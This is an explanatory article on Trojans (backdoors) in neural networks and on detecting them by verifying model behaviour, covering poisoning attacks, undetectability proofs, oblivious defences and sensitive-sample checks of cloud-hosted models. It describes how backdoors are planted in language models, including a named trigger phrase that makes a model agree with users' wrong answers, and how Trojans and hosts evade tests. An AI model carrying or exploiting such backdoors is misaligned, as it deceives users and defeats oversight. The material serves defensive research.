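# Detecting Trojans in Neural Networks by Verifying the Model's Behaviour

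## What a Trojan is and what it means to verify a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody can read a large network's behaviour from its weights the way an engineer reads source code, which leaves room for sabotage. A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a feature that the attacker chose. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compares the threat to hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that take effect only under rare conditions.

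In model verification, a defender tries to detect a Trojan from the network's behaviour. The defender states what the model should do, checks what it does, and treats a mismatch as a sign of a possible Trojan. The first step is hard because people train networks for tasks that they cannot write down as rules.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They sabotaged a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. This one located traffic signs in photographs and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in the copies, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Then they trained the network on the original and altered images together.

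The yellow square is the trigger, the feature of an input that activates the Trojan. The speed-limit class is the target, the output that the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Such an attack is measured by clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The sabotaged network had an average clean accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the Trojan, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. With a small picture of a flower as the trigger, the attack success rate was 93.7% and clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than that of the network without a Trojan. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign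 with 95% confidence.

Their formal definition has two conditions. Write $F_{\Theta}$ for the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\Theta^{adv}$ for the weights that the attacker supplies. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker needs

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy, $D_{valid}$ is a set of test examples that the user keeps back, and $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The other condition concerns triggered inputs. Whenever $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$, the sabotaged network has to give its highest probability to the class the attacker wants, and that class has to differ from the one an honestly trained network would pick. Real attacks meet this condition most of the time and not always, hence the success rate. The definition puts no restriction on $\mathcal{P}$. Any property of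 an input that the network can learn to recognise will serve.

In face recognition, the property can be as ordinary as wearing a particular pair of glasses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used reading glasses. The system recognises anyone who wears them as one particular person, say an employee with access to the whole building. A different pair of glasses has no effect. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced the attack with sunglasses pasted digitally onto the images. On a network that recognised 1,283 people, they measured 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tests the harder case of real objects in front of a real camera. It uses seven objects and 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, and reports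 that commonly available items work as triggers.

Some Trojans are triggered by a kind of scene rather than an added object. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies Trojans of this type. Earlier examples of such triggers include green cars and cars parked in front of a striped wall. The attacker adds nothing to the image, so there is no fixed pattern to find. In language models, a trigger can be a phrase, a topic or the course of a conversation, and the target is a type of behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Attacks also differ in which inputs they affect. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) separates class-agnostic Trojans, which send any triggered input to the target, from class-specific ones, which work only on inputs from certain source classes.

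### Trojans, errors and accidents

TrojAI, a research programme on Trojan detection run by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, had test teams build 19,264 networks, about half of them with Trojans. Even though the programme knew which networks had Trojans, it had trouble with the definition. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that a network which consistently misclassifies some category may contain a Trojan or may simply be badly trained. This ambiguity repeatedly caused false alarms, and the competing teams had to build filters against them. A buyer also has to tell a Trojan from poor training. As Liu and colleagues observed in *Neural Trojans*, users tolerate an occasional mistake from a neural network, so a single wrong answer is no evidence of malice.

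Adversarial examples can be mistaken for Trojans. These are inputs that someone alters, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail, and they also work on networks without Trojans. One kind is a single patch that fools the network on many different images, much as a trigger does. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor. They note that an attacker can choose a Trojan's trigger freely, whereas the model's weaknesses determine the form of an adversarial patch, and that a trigger usually succeeds far more often.

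Models can also learn trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary data, and these are called natural Trojans. A network whose training images show cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Output tests alone often can't distinguish natural Trojans from planted ones. They can show that a model responds to a trigger, but whether anyone planted it, and who, depends on the model's history.

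### How a Trojan gets in, and what the defender holds

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three ways to introduce a Trojan: through training data, outsourced training, or a ready-made model. Each leaves the defender with different materials, which determine what checks are possible.

Poisoning the training data requires the least of the attacker. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 doctored samples in a training set of about 600,000 to get an attack success rate above 90%, and their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. In this scenario, the victim trains the model and so has the weights, the training procedure and the full dataset, but has no assurance that the data is clean. Training a second copy for comparison would not help, because the same data would plant the same Trojan. Reese and colleagues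 point out that vetting every sample is also unrealistic once a dataset draws on the open internet.

When training is outsourced, the data are clean but the trainer may be malicious. The user sends a dataset and a network design to a cloud provider and receives weights. *Fine-Pruning* assumes that the attacker has full control over training and can add samples, change the training settings or even set weights by hand. The user still has the clean training data, a held-out validation set that the provider never sees, and white-box access to the result, meaning the ability to read the weights and compute gradients (how the output changes with small changes to the input or the weights). Getting a trusted copy, a version of the model known to be untampered, would require the training run that the user could not afford. Even with a second, honest run, an exact comparison would not show whether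 the provider had tampered with the model. Berta and colleagues note that parallel computation and numerical effects make two runs differ even with identical data and instructions, so a dishonest provider can pass off tampering as normal variation.

A person who downloads a finished model gets the weights and perhaps a public test set, but seldom the training data. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) contrasts this recipient, who has only the parameters, with the trainer, who also has access to the data and the training process. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that the user of a downloaded language model has only black-box access, which means they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. This assumption is pessimistic for someone with the file on disk, but realistic for customers who reach a model through a company's online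 interface.

Further training does not reliably remove an inherited Trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a sabotaged US sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A model that started from a clean network scored 72.7% and 70.2% respectively. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines the same risk for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, when developers fine-tune them from a compromised base model.

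Tampering after release is a variant of this route, but the defender has an advantage because the original model was sound and its owner may still have it. An attacker might replace the file on a server, or alter the weights in a computer's memory while the model runs. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that flips 84 bits out of 88 million and succeeds up to 92% of the time. Users can detect a replaced file by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with the published one. Gu and colleagues found a popular public model whose download did not match its published hash, yet none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. They suspected an innocent oversight, but a malicious swap would presumably have gone unnoticed too.

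These three routes are not the only ones. Gao and colleagues count six, including poisoned software libraries and training that many participants share. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that nearly 60% concern a model after training. They describe access to a small set of clean examples as the standard assumption throughout. A defender who has only a downloaded file has to get those examples from somewhere else.

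### Verification among the defences

Surveys of the field describe behavioural checking as a class of defence, but the name for it has changed over time. A 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues calls it neural network verification, and warns that it has to be very exact because triggers are so specific. For example, if the trigger is a particular pair of reading glasses, a tester who suspects eyewear and tries a dozen other pairs will see the system behave normally.

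Wang and colleagues define model verification as the class of methods that raise a flag when they find an anomaly in the model's functionality. They place four methods in this class: a statistical check of a written property, a set of test inputs chosen for their sensitivity to changed weights, a measurement of the model's response to noise, and a test of how well perturbations transfer from one image to another.

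Their boundary is hard to defend because they list, under the separate heading of trigger detection, a method that feeds specially learned patterns to a model and judges the model by its predictions, which would ordinarily count as behavioural checking. Others divide the field differently. Gao and colleagues separate inspection of data from inspection of models, and divide each by whether it happens before deployment or during use. Abad and colleagues sort defences by whether they operate on inputs, internal features or parameters, which puts Neural Cleanse, a trigger search used to judge a whole model, in the same group as a filter for individual images. In TrojAI, the main division was between weight analysis and trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger.

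It is more useful to classify methods by the evidence they use to reach a verdict. A method that flags a model because of the model's outputs is a form of model verification, even if surveys call it something else or it needs white-box access to choose its inputs. Trigger inversion therefore counts, although it usually relies on gradients. STRIP, a filter that perturbs an incoming input and checks how the model's predictions change, is a borderline case because its evidence is behavioural but its verdict is about that one input, not the model.

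Two related approaches do not count as verifying the model's behaviour. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a Trojan in the parameters without running the model on any input. Reese and colleagues found that it is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison.

Input inspection examines individual inputs for signs of a trigger, in the training data or during use. It can stop a poisoned sample or a triggered request without determining whether the model contains a Trojan.

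### Four kinds of expected behaviour

Verification needs an expectation to check against, and the word covers four different things.

The simplest check is accuracy on test data. The expected outputs are the correct labels, and the model passes if it matches them often enough to meet the threshold $a^*$ in the definition above. Almost any user can run this check.

A defender can also compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy instead of with labels. The defender gives both models the same inputs and looks for differences. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only tests whether the model is still the one its owner released. Even a mistake that both models make is evidence that the model is unchanged.

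A written property is a precise statement about inputs and outputs that the model should satisfy. For the sign classifier, it might be that no sticker covering less than a tenth of a stop sign makes the model label it a speed-limit sign. Checking a written property requires no second model and can cover inputs nobody has collected. But whoever writes the property has to anticipate the form of the trigger. Checking the sticker property, for example, would not reveal a Trojan triggered by rain.

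The remaining expectation is statistical: the way clean models usually respond. Berta and colleagues offer a clear instance. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training provider as a mystery shopper would, and separately trains a small pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models on the same data. Given a measure $d$ of the distance between two models, the suspect model $\theta$ gets the score

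$$s(\theta) = \mathrm{med}\{d(\theta, \theta_i)\}$$

the median of its distances from the clean models $\theta_i$ in the pool. The authority calls the model clean if the score is no higher than a threshold, which it sets to separate the clean and poisoned models of its own pool as well as possible. Many trigger searches rest on a looser version of the same expectation. In a clean classifier it normally takes a large change to push images of every kind into one class, so a model in which a tiny patch does the job stands out. A natural Trojan will stand out too.

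The choice among the four depends largely on what the defender has. The owner of a model that someone may have altered can compare it with the original. A customer of a training service has clean data and, with enough computing power, could build a pool as the mystery shopper does. Someone who has downloaded a model of uncertain origin usually has neither option and will most likely start with a test set.

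## Why ordinary testing misses a Trojan

A test set measures clean accuracy, which an attacker has an incentive to keep high. The user won't deploy a model that scores below their threshold. The attacker doesn't see the user's test examples but has little need to, because those examples are unlikely to contain the trigger.

### Accuracy scores of sabotaged networks

Gu and colleagues tried their attack on handwritten digits before moving to traffic signs. A clean network read the digits with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers trained 90 sabotaged networks, one for every way of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. On ordinary images, these networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the clean network's to 0.17 points above it. On triggered images, every sabotaged network gave the attacker's chosen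 digit at least 99.91% of the time. The researchers had confirmed that the corner is dark in every ordinary image, so a user could run the entire test set without setting off the Trojan.

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) report an even smaller difference. They trained ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The clean network scored 91.34% on the 10,000 test images. A network with a Trojan scored 91.36%, or two more images correct, and its trigger worked 99.0% of the time. Four more Trojaned networks, with other targets or fainter or stronger triggers, scored between 91.09% and 91.38%. A score of this size varies by about 0.3 points by chance from one sample of 10,000 images to another, which is more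 than any of these differences.

In the traffic-sign experiment with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the Trojan did lower accuracy on clean images, from 90.0% to 87.1% on average and from 88.3% to 76.3% on speed-limit signs. A user who checked each class separately and had a Trojan-free network for comparison would have noticed a problem, but a buyer who required only, say, 85% accuracy on average would have accepted the network. Low accuracy on one class is also poor evidence of sabotage, as TrojAI's false alarms showed.

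Language models show the same pattern at a much larger scale. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A hundred such documents were too few. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a smaller experiment, they planted a Trojan that made a model switch from English to German, and then tried phrases that resembled the trigger. The model mostly carried on in English, so a tester who tried a phrase close to the trigger would probably have missed the Trojan.

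### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose that a random test input contains the trigger with probability $p$. All of $n$ independent tests miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, the tester needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ tests. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so $n$ is roughly $3/p$.

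If one input in a million contains the trigger, a tester needs about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input. A test set of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including one.

Even when a test happens to include the trigger, the tester may not notice. A classifier with 91.34% accuracy makes about 260,000 ordinary mistakes in three million tests, and the Trojan would add about three more. The tester can't distinguish those three from the rest without already suspecting what they have in common.

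Suppose the trigger is a patch of three by three colour pixels, the size Erichson and colleagues used. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so the patch consists of 27 values of 8 bits and can take $2^{216}$ forms, or about $10^{65}$. A tester who pasted random patches into the right place would need about $3 \times 10^{65}$ attempts to hit one particular pattern. Fewer would probably be enough, because a network will probably also react to patterns close to the trigger. But even under the generous assumption that it reacts whenever each of the 27 values falls in the correct half of its range, $p$ is $2^{-27}$, or one in 134 million, and the tester still needs about 400 million patches.

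In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) describes a text trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", that makes a small language model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Triggers of this kind worked nearly every time in Khilar's models and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Four random tokens therefore have a one in $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ chance of matching it. A 95% chance of finding a match requires about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ tries, which would take more than half a million years at a million tries a second. Longer test prompts help because the phrase could start at any point in them, but even with a thousand possible starting points, the search would take over 500 years.

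These figures are for a tester who doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Attackers may well choose a simple one, such as a white square in the corner, and a tester who thinks to try it will find that Trojan in a few minutes. But an attacker can avoid any trigger that testers are known to try.

### What a clean record establishes

By the same calculation, if $n$ random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For ten thousand tests, that bound is 0.03%. It holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

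Let $p$ be the probability that a random input contains the trigger, and let $s$ be the attack success rate. On random inputs, a Trojan adds failures at a rate of at most $p \times s$, which is about one in a million if $p$ is one in a million and $s$ is 99%. But the attacker sends inputs that contain the trigger, and on those the failure rate is $s$. One failure in a million uses may be acceptable for a part that breaks by accident, whereas with a Trojan the attacker decides when the failures happen.

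*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside company. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a Trojan, and it sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which insignificant digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Random spot checks will not reveal this, because honest applicants almost never enter the right digits by chance.

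### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a better strategy than random sampling cannot detect some Trojans. A tester using such a strategy would choose each input based on the model's earlier answers, and might search for weak points.

Their setting has an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier $h$, and a malicious one, which returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change an input slightly so that $\tilde{h}$ flips its answer. The Trojan is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the two classifiers apart by sending inputs and reading outputs. To make this exact, let $A$ be any testing algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $\lambda$, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. Let $A$ output 1 when it suspects a Trojan.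 The condition is

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}(\lambda)=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde{h}}(\lambda)=1]\right| \leq \lambda^{-\omega(1)}$$

where the superscript shows which classifier $A$ can query, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In other words, the tester raises the alarm almost equally often for the honest classifier and for the sabotaged one.

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a Trojan that meets this condition. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography is built on the assumption that such functions exist.

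The proof links the Trojan to digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The Trojan responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature. On all other inputs, the Trojaned classifier gives the same answer as the original, so those answers don't help the tester choose the next query. The tester would have to forge a signature to see a difference, so an efficient testing strategy would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. The proof rests on the assumption that no such method exists. Access to the original classifier doesn't help, since the tester still can't find an input on which the two disagree.

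The theorem applies only to efficient testers. A tester with unlimited time could try every input, and anyone can do so if the model accepts only a few thousand different inputs. The theorem also applies only to testers who do nothing but send queries. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

### Hiding a Trojan from someone who reads the weights

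White-box undetectability is the stronger condition that no efficient algorithm can tell the two classifiers apart even with a complete description of each, including the weights. The 2022 result for this condition is much narrower and covers a method called random Fourier features. This method produces a network with a single hidden layer, and the weights into that layer are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

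*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the argument needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which the pretrained models people download don't have, and that the 2022 paper includes no test on a real architecture. Anyone who sees a single input that triggers this Trojan can also work out how to trigger the model on other inputs, a weakness that the signature-based Trojan doesn't have.

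In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can make sense of its code. Companies might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of the technique for which cryptographers have candidate designs. The result extends to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem compares the backdoored network with an honest one that has also been obfuscated, so it doesn't cover a buyer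 who insists on an unobfuscated network.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of deep networks. It shows that a trainer can plant a Trojan that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect from the full weights. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs have to be whole numbers from a limited range. The Trojan lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. Honestly trained networks of this class contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The sabotage consists mainly in the trainer knowing how to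 find the pairs in the sabotaged network, which helps explain why examining that network can't reveal it.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test and proves a related limit. No detector can work against every possible attacker unless the set of possible inputs is very small, so a detector has to assume something about the attacker, openly or not. The paper adds that many published methods still succeed in particular scenarios.

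### How much the theorems say about real attacks

The theorems show that undetectable Trojans can exist, but not that anyone has used one, and most attacks in the experimental literature work differently. Khilar observes that the cryptographic results assume an adversary who constructs the weights, whereas many attackers can only add bad examples to the data that someone else uses to train the model.

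This kind of poisoning tends to leave traces. For instance, the networks that Erichson and colleagues poisoned had normal accuracy but gave overconfident answers to random noise. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves doubted that data poisoning could meet the white-box standard, because existing statistical methods already detect such traces.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) examined whether a defender can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. When an attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn this rule from inputs labelled according to whether they contain the trigger. If it succeeds, the model responds to new triggered inputs but not to others. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule with the same accuracy. A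 rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant in this way.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's sabotaged models distinguished triggered from ordinary sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, in a form that cryptographers use because it is hard to learn. On this rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

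This helps a defender who has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but a buyer deciding whether to install a model usually has none. Kaneko tried to generate examples with an existing trigger search and label them using the sabotaged model's own responses. This worked for triggers made up of a few required phrases, but mostly failed when the trigger needed ten phrases at once. Kaneko says that detecting whether a model has a Trojan at all is a separate problem, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also does not cover a dishonest training company, which can set the weights or the random numbers directly.

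### Defences that do not need detection

If some Trojans are undetectable, a user might still be able to prevent or disable them. When a customer only rents computing power, the provider could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training procedure. This would not prevent the white-box Trojans of 2022 unless the customer also controlled the random numbers, because the attacker changes only those. Producing the proof also takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach is harder to apply when the customer is paying for the provider's expertise and has no agreed procedure to check.

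Further training, already unreliable against the traffic-sign Trojan, can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that standard training steps leave unchanged. They were more hopeful about smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. Smoothing neutralises a trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that still works.

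Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give a method with firmer guarantees. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, then add the two results. The user repeats this with different values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. This works because most of the queries use inputs on which the program is right, whatever $x$ and $y$ are.

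For a model that predicts a number, the corresponding method avoids querying the suspicious input. It queries the model at two random points on a straight line with that input, extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer at the input, and takes the median estimate over many repetitions. The attacker may have corrupted the model's answers at and near the input, but the random points almost always miss that region. This protects the user for the same reason that ordinary testing misses the Trojan. Accuracy testing also becomes useful again, because the method only requires the model to be right on most inputs, which a held-out test set can establish.

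The proofs apply only when the correct answers are close to a simple function: a linear function, a polynomial or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. There is no reason to think that the correct labels for photographs or sentences fit any of these.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who judges each input as it arrives instead of judging the model. In the paper's game, the attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a trigger and on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of other inputs. The trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could pick it freely would win too easily. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which pair it was given.

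A defender with unlimited computing power can predict the function's output on an input from a small random sample of its other outputs, then repeat this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. This works when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, the defender can still succeed for any class that is efficiently learnable from random examples. But Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for logical circuits of polynomial size, under cryptographic assumptions like those of Kalavasis and colleagues. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence is guaranteed to work for all of them. The networks that ordinary training produces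 may be easier to defend.

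## Comparing a deployed model with a trusted copy

Suppose a company has trained a face-recognition model and uploaded it to a cloud service, which runs it for the company's customers. The company still has the original and wants to know whether the service is running it unchanged. An attacker could have altered the model during upload or in storage, or the service could have replaced it with a smaller one to save money. Any departure from the original is a reason to investigate, so the company doesn't need to guess what a Trojan's trigger might look like.

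### When a file hash is enough

A cryptographic hash shows whether a deployed model is identical to the trusted copy if the person who computes it also controls the file that runs, as someone who downloads a model does. On a cloud service, the host computes the hash. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that a dishonest host can keep the original file, report its hash and answer customers with an altered model. Asking for the file back doesn't help, since the host can return the original. A reported hash can still reveal that the file was accidentally damaged, or replaced by an outside attacker who couldn't falsify the report.

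Special hardware can make the hash trustworthy again. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can hash the software and weights it loads and sign the result. The owner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a language model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor, this protection reduced the tokens generated per second by 15% when the system handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once. If the host doesn't offer this service, the owner can only send inputs and examine the outputs.

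### Inputs that react to changes in the weights

Ordinary inputs are a poor choice for comparing a deployed model with a trusted copy, because attackers design Trojans to leave the model's outputs on those inputs unchanged. He et al. instead use the trusted copy to compute "sensitive samples", which are inputs whose outputs change when someone alters the weights even slightly.

Write $f(W,x)$ for the model's outputs on input $x$, where $W$ is the set of weights under examination. If an attacker changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, each output changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, multiplied by $\Delta w$. The owner doesn't know $\Delta w$, so the method looks for the input with the largest gradients overall:

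$$v=\arg\max_x \left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2$$

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared derivatives of each output with respect to each weight.

A model with two parameters shows why some inputs are so much more useful than others. Let the model take a single number $x$ and give the probability of class A as $p=\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $w=2$ and $b=-4$. It is undecided at $x=2$. The derivatives of $p$ with respect to $w$ and $b$ are $p(1-p)x$ and $p(1-p)$, so the sensitivity is

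$$S(x)=p^2(1-p)^2(x^2+1).$$

At $x=5$ the model's output is close to 1, and $S$ is about 0.00016. At $x=2.2$, $S$ is about 0.34, some 2,000 times larger. If an attacker raises $w$ to 2.1, the output at $x=5$ rises only from 0.9975 to 0.9985, while the output at $x=2.2$ rises from 0.60 to 0.65. At $x=1.95$ the output rises from 0.475 to 0.524, which changes the predicted class.

Even at a highly sensitive input, some parameter changes don't affect the output. For example, raising $w$ by 0.1 and lowering $b$ by 0.22 leaves the output at $x=2.2$ unchanged because the two changes cancel out. They don't cancel at any other $x$, so a second sample would reveal them if the service reported its outputs precisely enough.

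The samples also have to look ordinary, because a host that recognises a test can answer it with the original model. The algorithm starts from a real image and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase the sensitivity, keeping them within the normal range of brightness. It stops when the image differs from the original by a set amount, or after 1,000 steps. However, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that hosts can usually recognise the tests of this and four similar methods.

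The last step is to choose a few samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is large enough. While it outputs zero, an attacker can change the weights leading from it to the next layer without affecting the result. He et al. therefore generate 100 sensitive samples, pick the one that activates the most neurons, and then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In one example, ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. An attacker who changed only the weights leading out of the other 800 would have left all ten outputs unchanged.

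The owner records the trusted copy's output for each chosen sample, sends the samples to the service, and raises the alarm if any answer differs from the recorded output.

### Detection rates

He and colleagues altered several image classifiers and counted how often the altered model gave at least one sample a different top label. The service returned only the top label, which gives the owner the least information for detecting a change.

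| Change to the model | Network | 1 query | 2 queries | 3 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan planted by retraining | Face recognition, 16 layers | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | Traffic signs, 7 layers | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a 100 km/h limit | Traffic signs, 7 layers | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 32 | CIFAR-10 photographs, 7 layers | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

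Two ordinary images exposed the first stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. In a further experiment, the method detected more than 95% of changes that added random noise to 1% of the weights of a single-layer face classifier.

When the service returned the top three labels instead of one, a single sample always exposed the change in all four rows of the table. Probabilities helped less consistently. For the compressed network, one sample revealed the change 71% of the time when the service gave every class's probability to two decimal places. Many of the probabilities were so small that they rounded to zero.

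Only the first row of the table concerns a Trojan, and the percentages come from repeated choices of samples, so they don't show how much detection varies between Trojans. Hoque and colleagues tested the method on 270 altered networks built from three designs and three datasets. The average sensitive sample changed its top label on 30.6% of the networks with Trojans, compared with 6.4% for ordinary images. If queries gave independent results, ten sensitive samples would expose a Trojan 97% of the time and ten ordinary images 49% of the time. Both figures would be lower if some Trojans affected hardly any samples.

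For other changes, sensitive samples lost their advantage over ordinary images. Storing the weights with fewer bits changed the label of 18.8% of sensitive samples and 21.1% of ordinary images. Flipping at most five bits in a network's weights changed the label of 0.03% of sensitive samples and 2.3% of ordinary images. Two newer methods search for inputs on which several classes are nearly tied, and their samples changed labels on 76% and 79% of the networks with Trojans.

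### What a mismatch means

With sensitive samples, the owner compares the service's answers with the trusted copy's answers, so where the copy is wrong, a correct answer from the service is a sign of tampering. Descriptions of the method often say incorrectly that the owner compares the service's answers with the correct labels.

The method therefore detects changes made since the owner saved the copy. It can't find a Trojan that was already in the copy, because the copy and the deployed model will give the same output for every input, including triggered ones. A company that downloads a Trojaned model, uploads it to a cloud service and checks it with sensitive samples will find nothing wrong.

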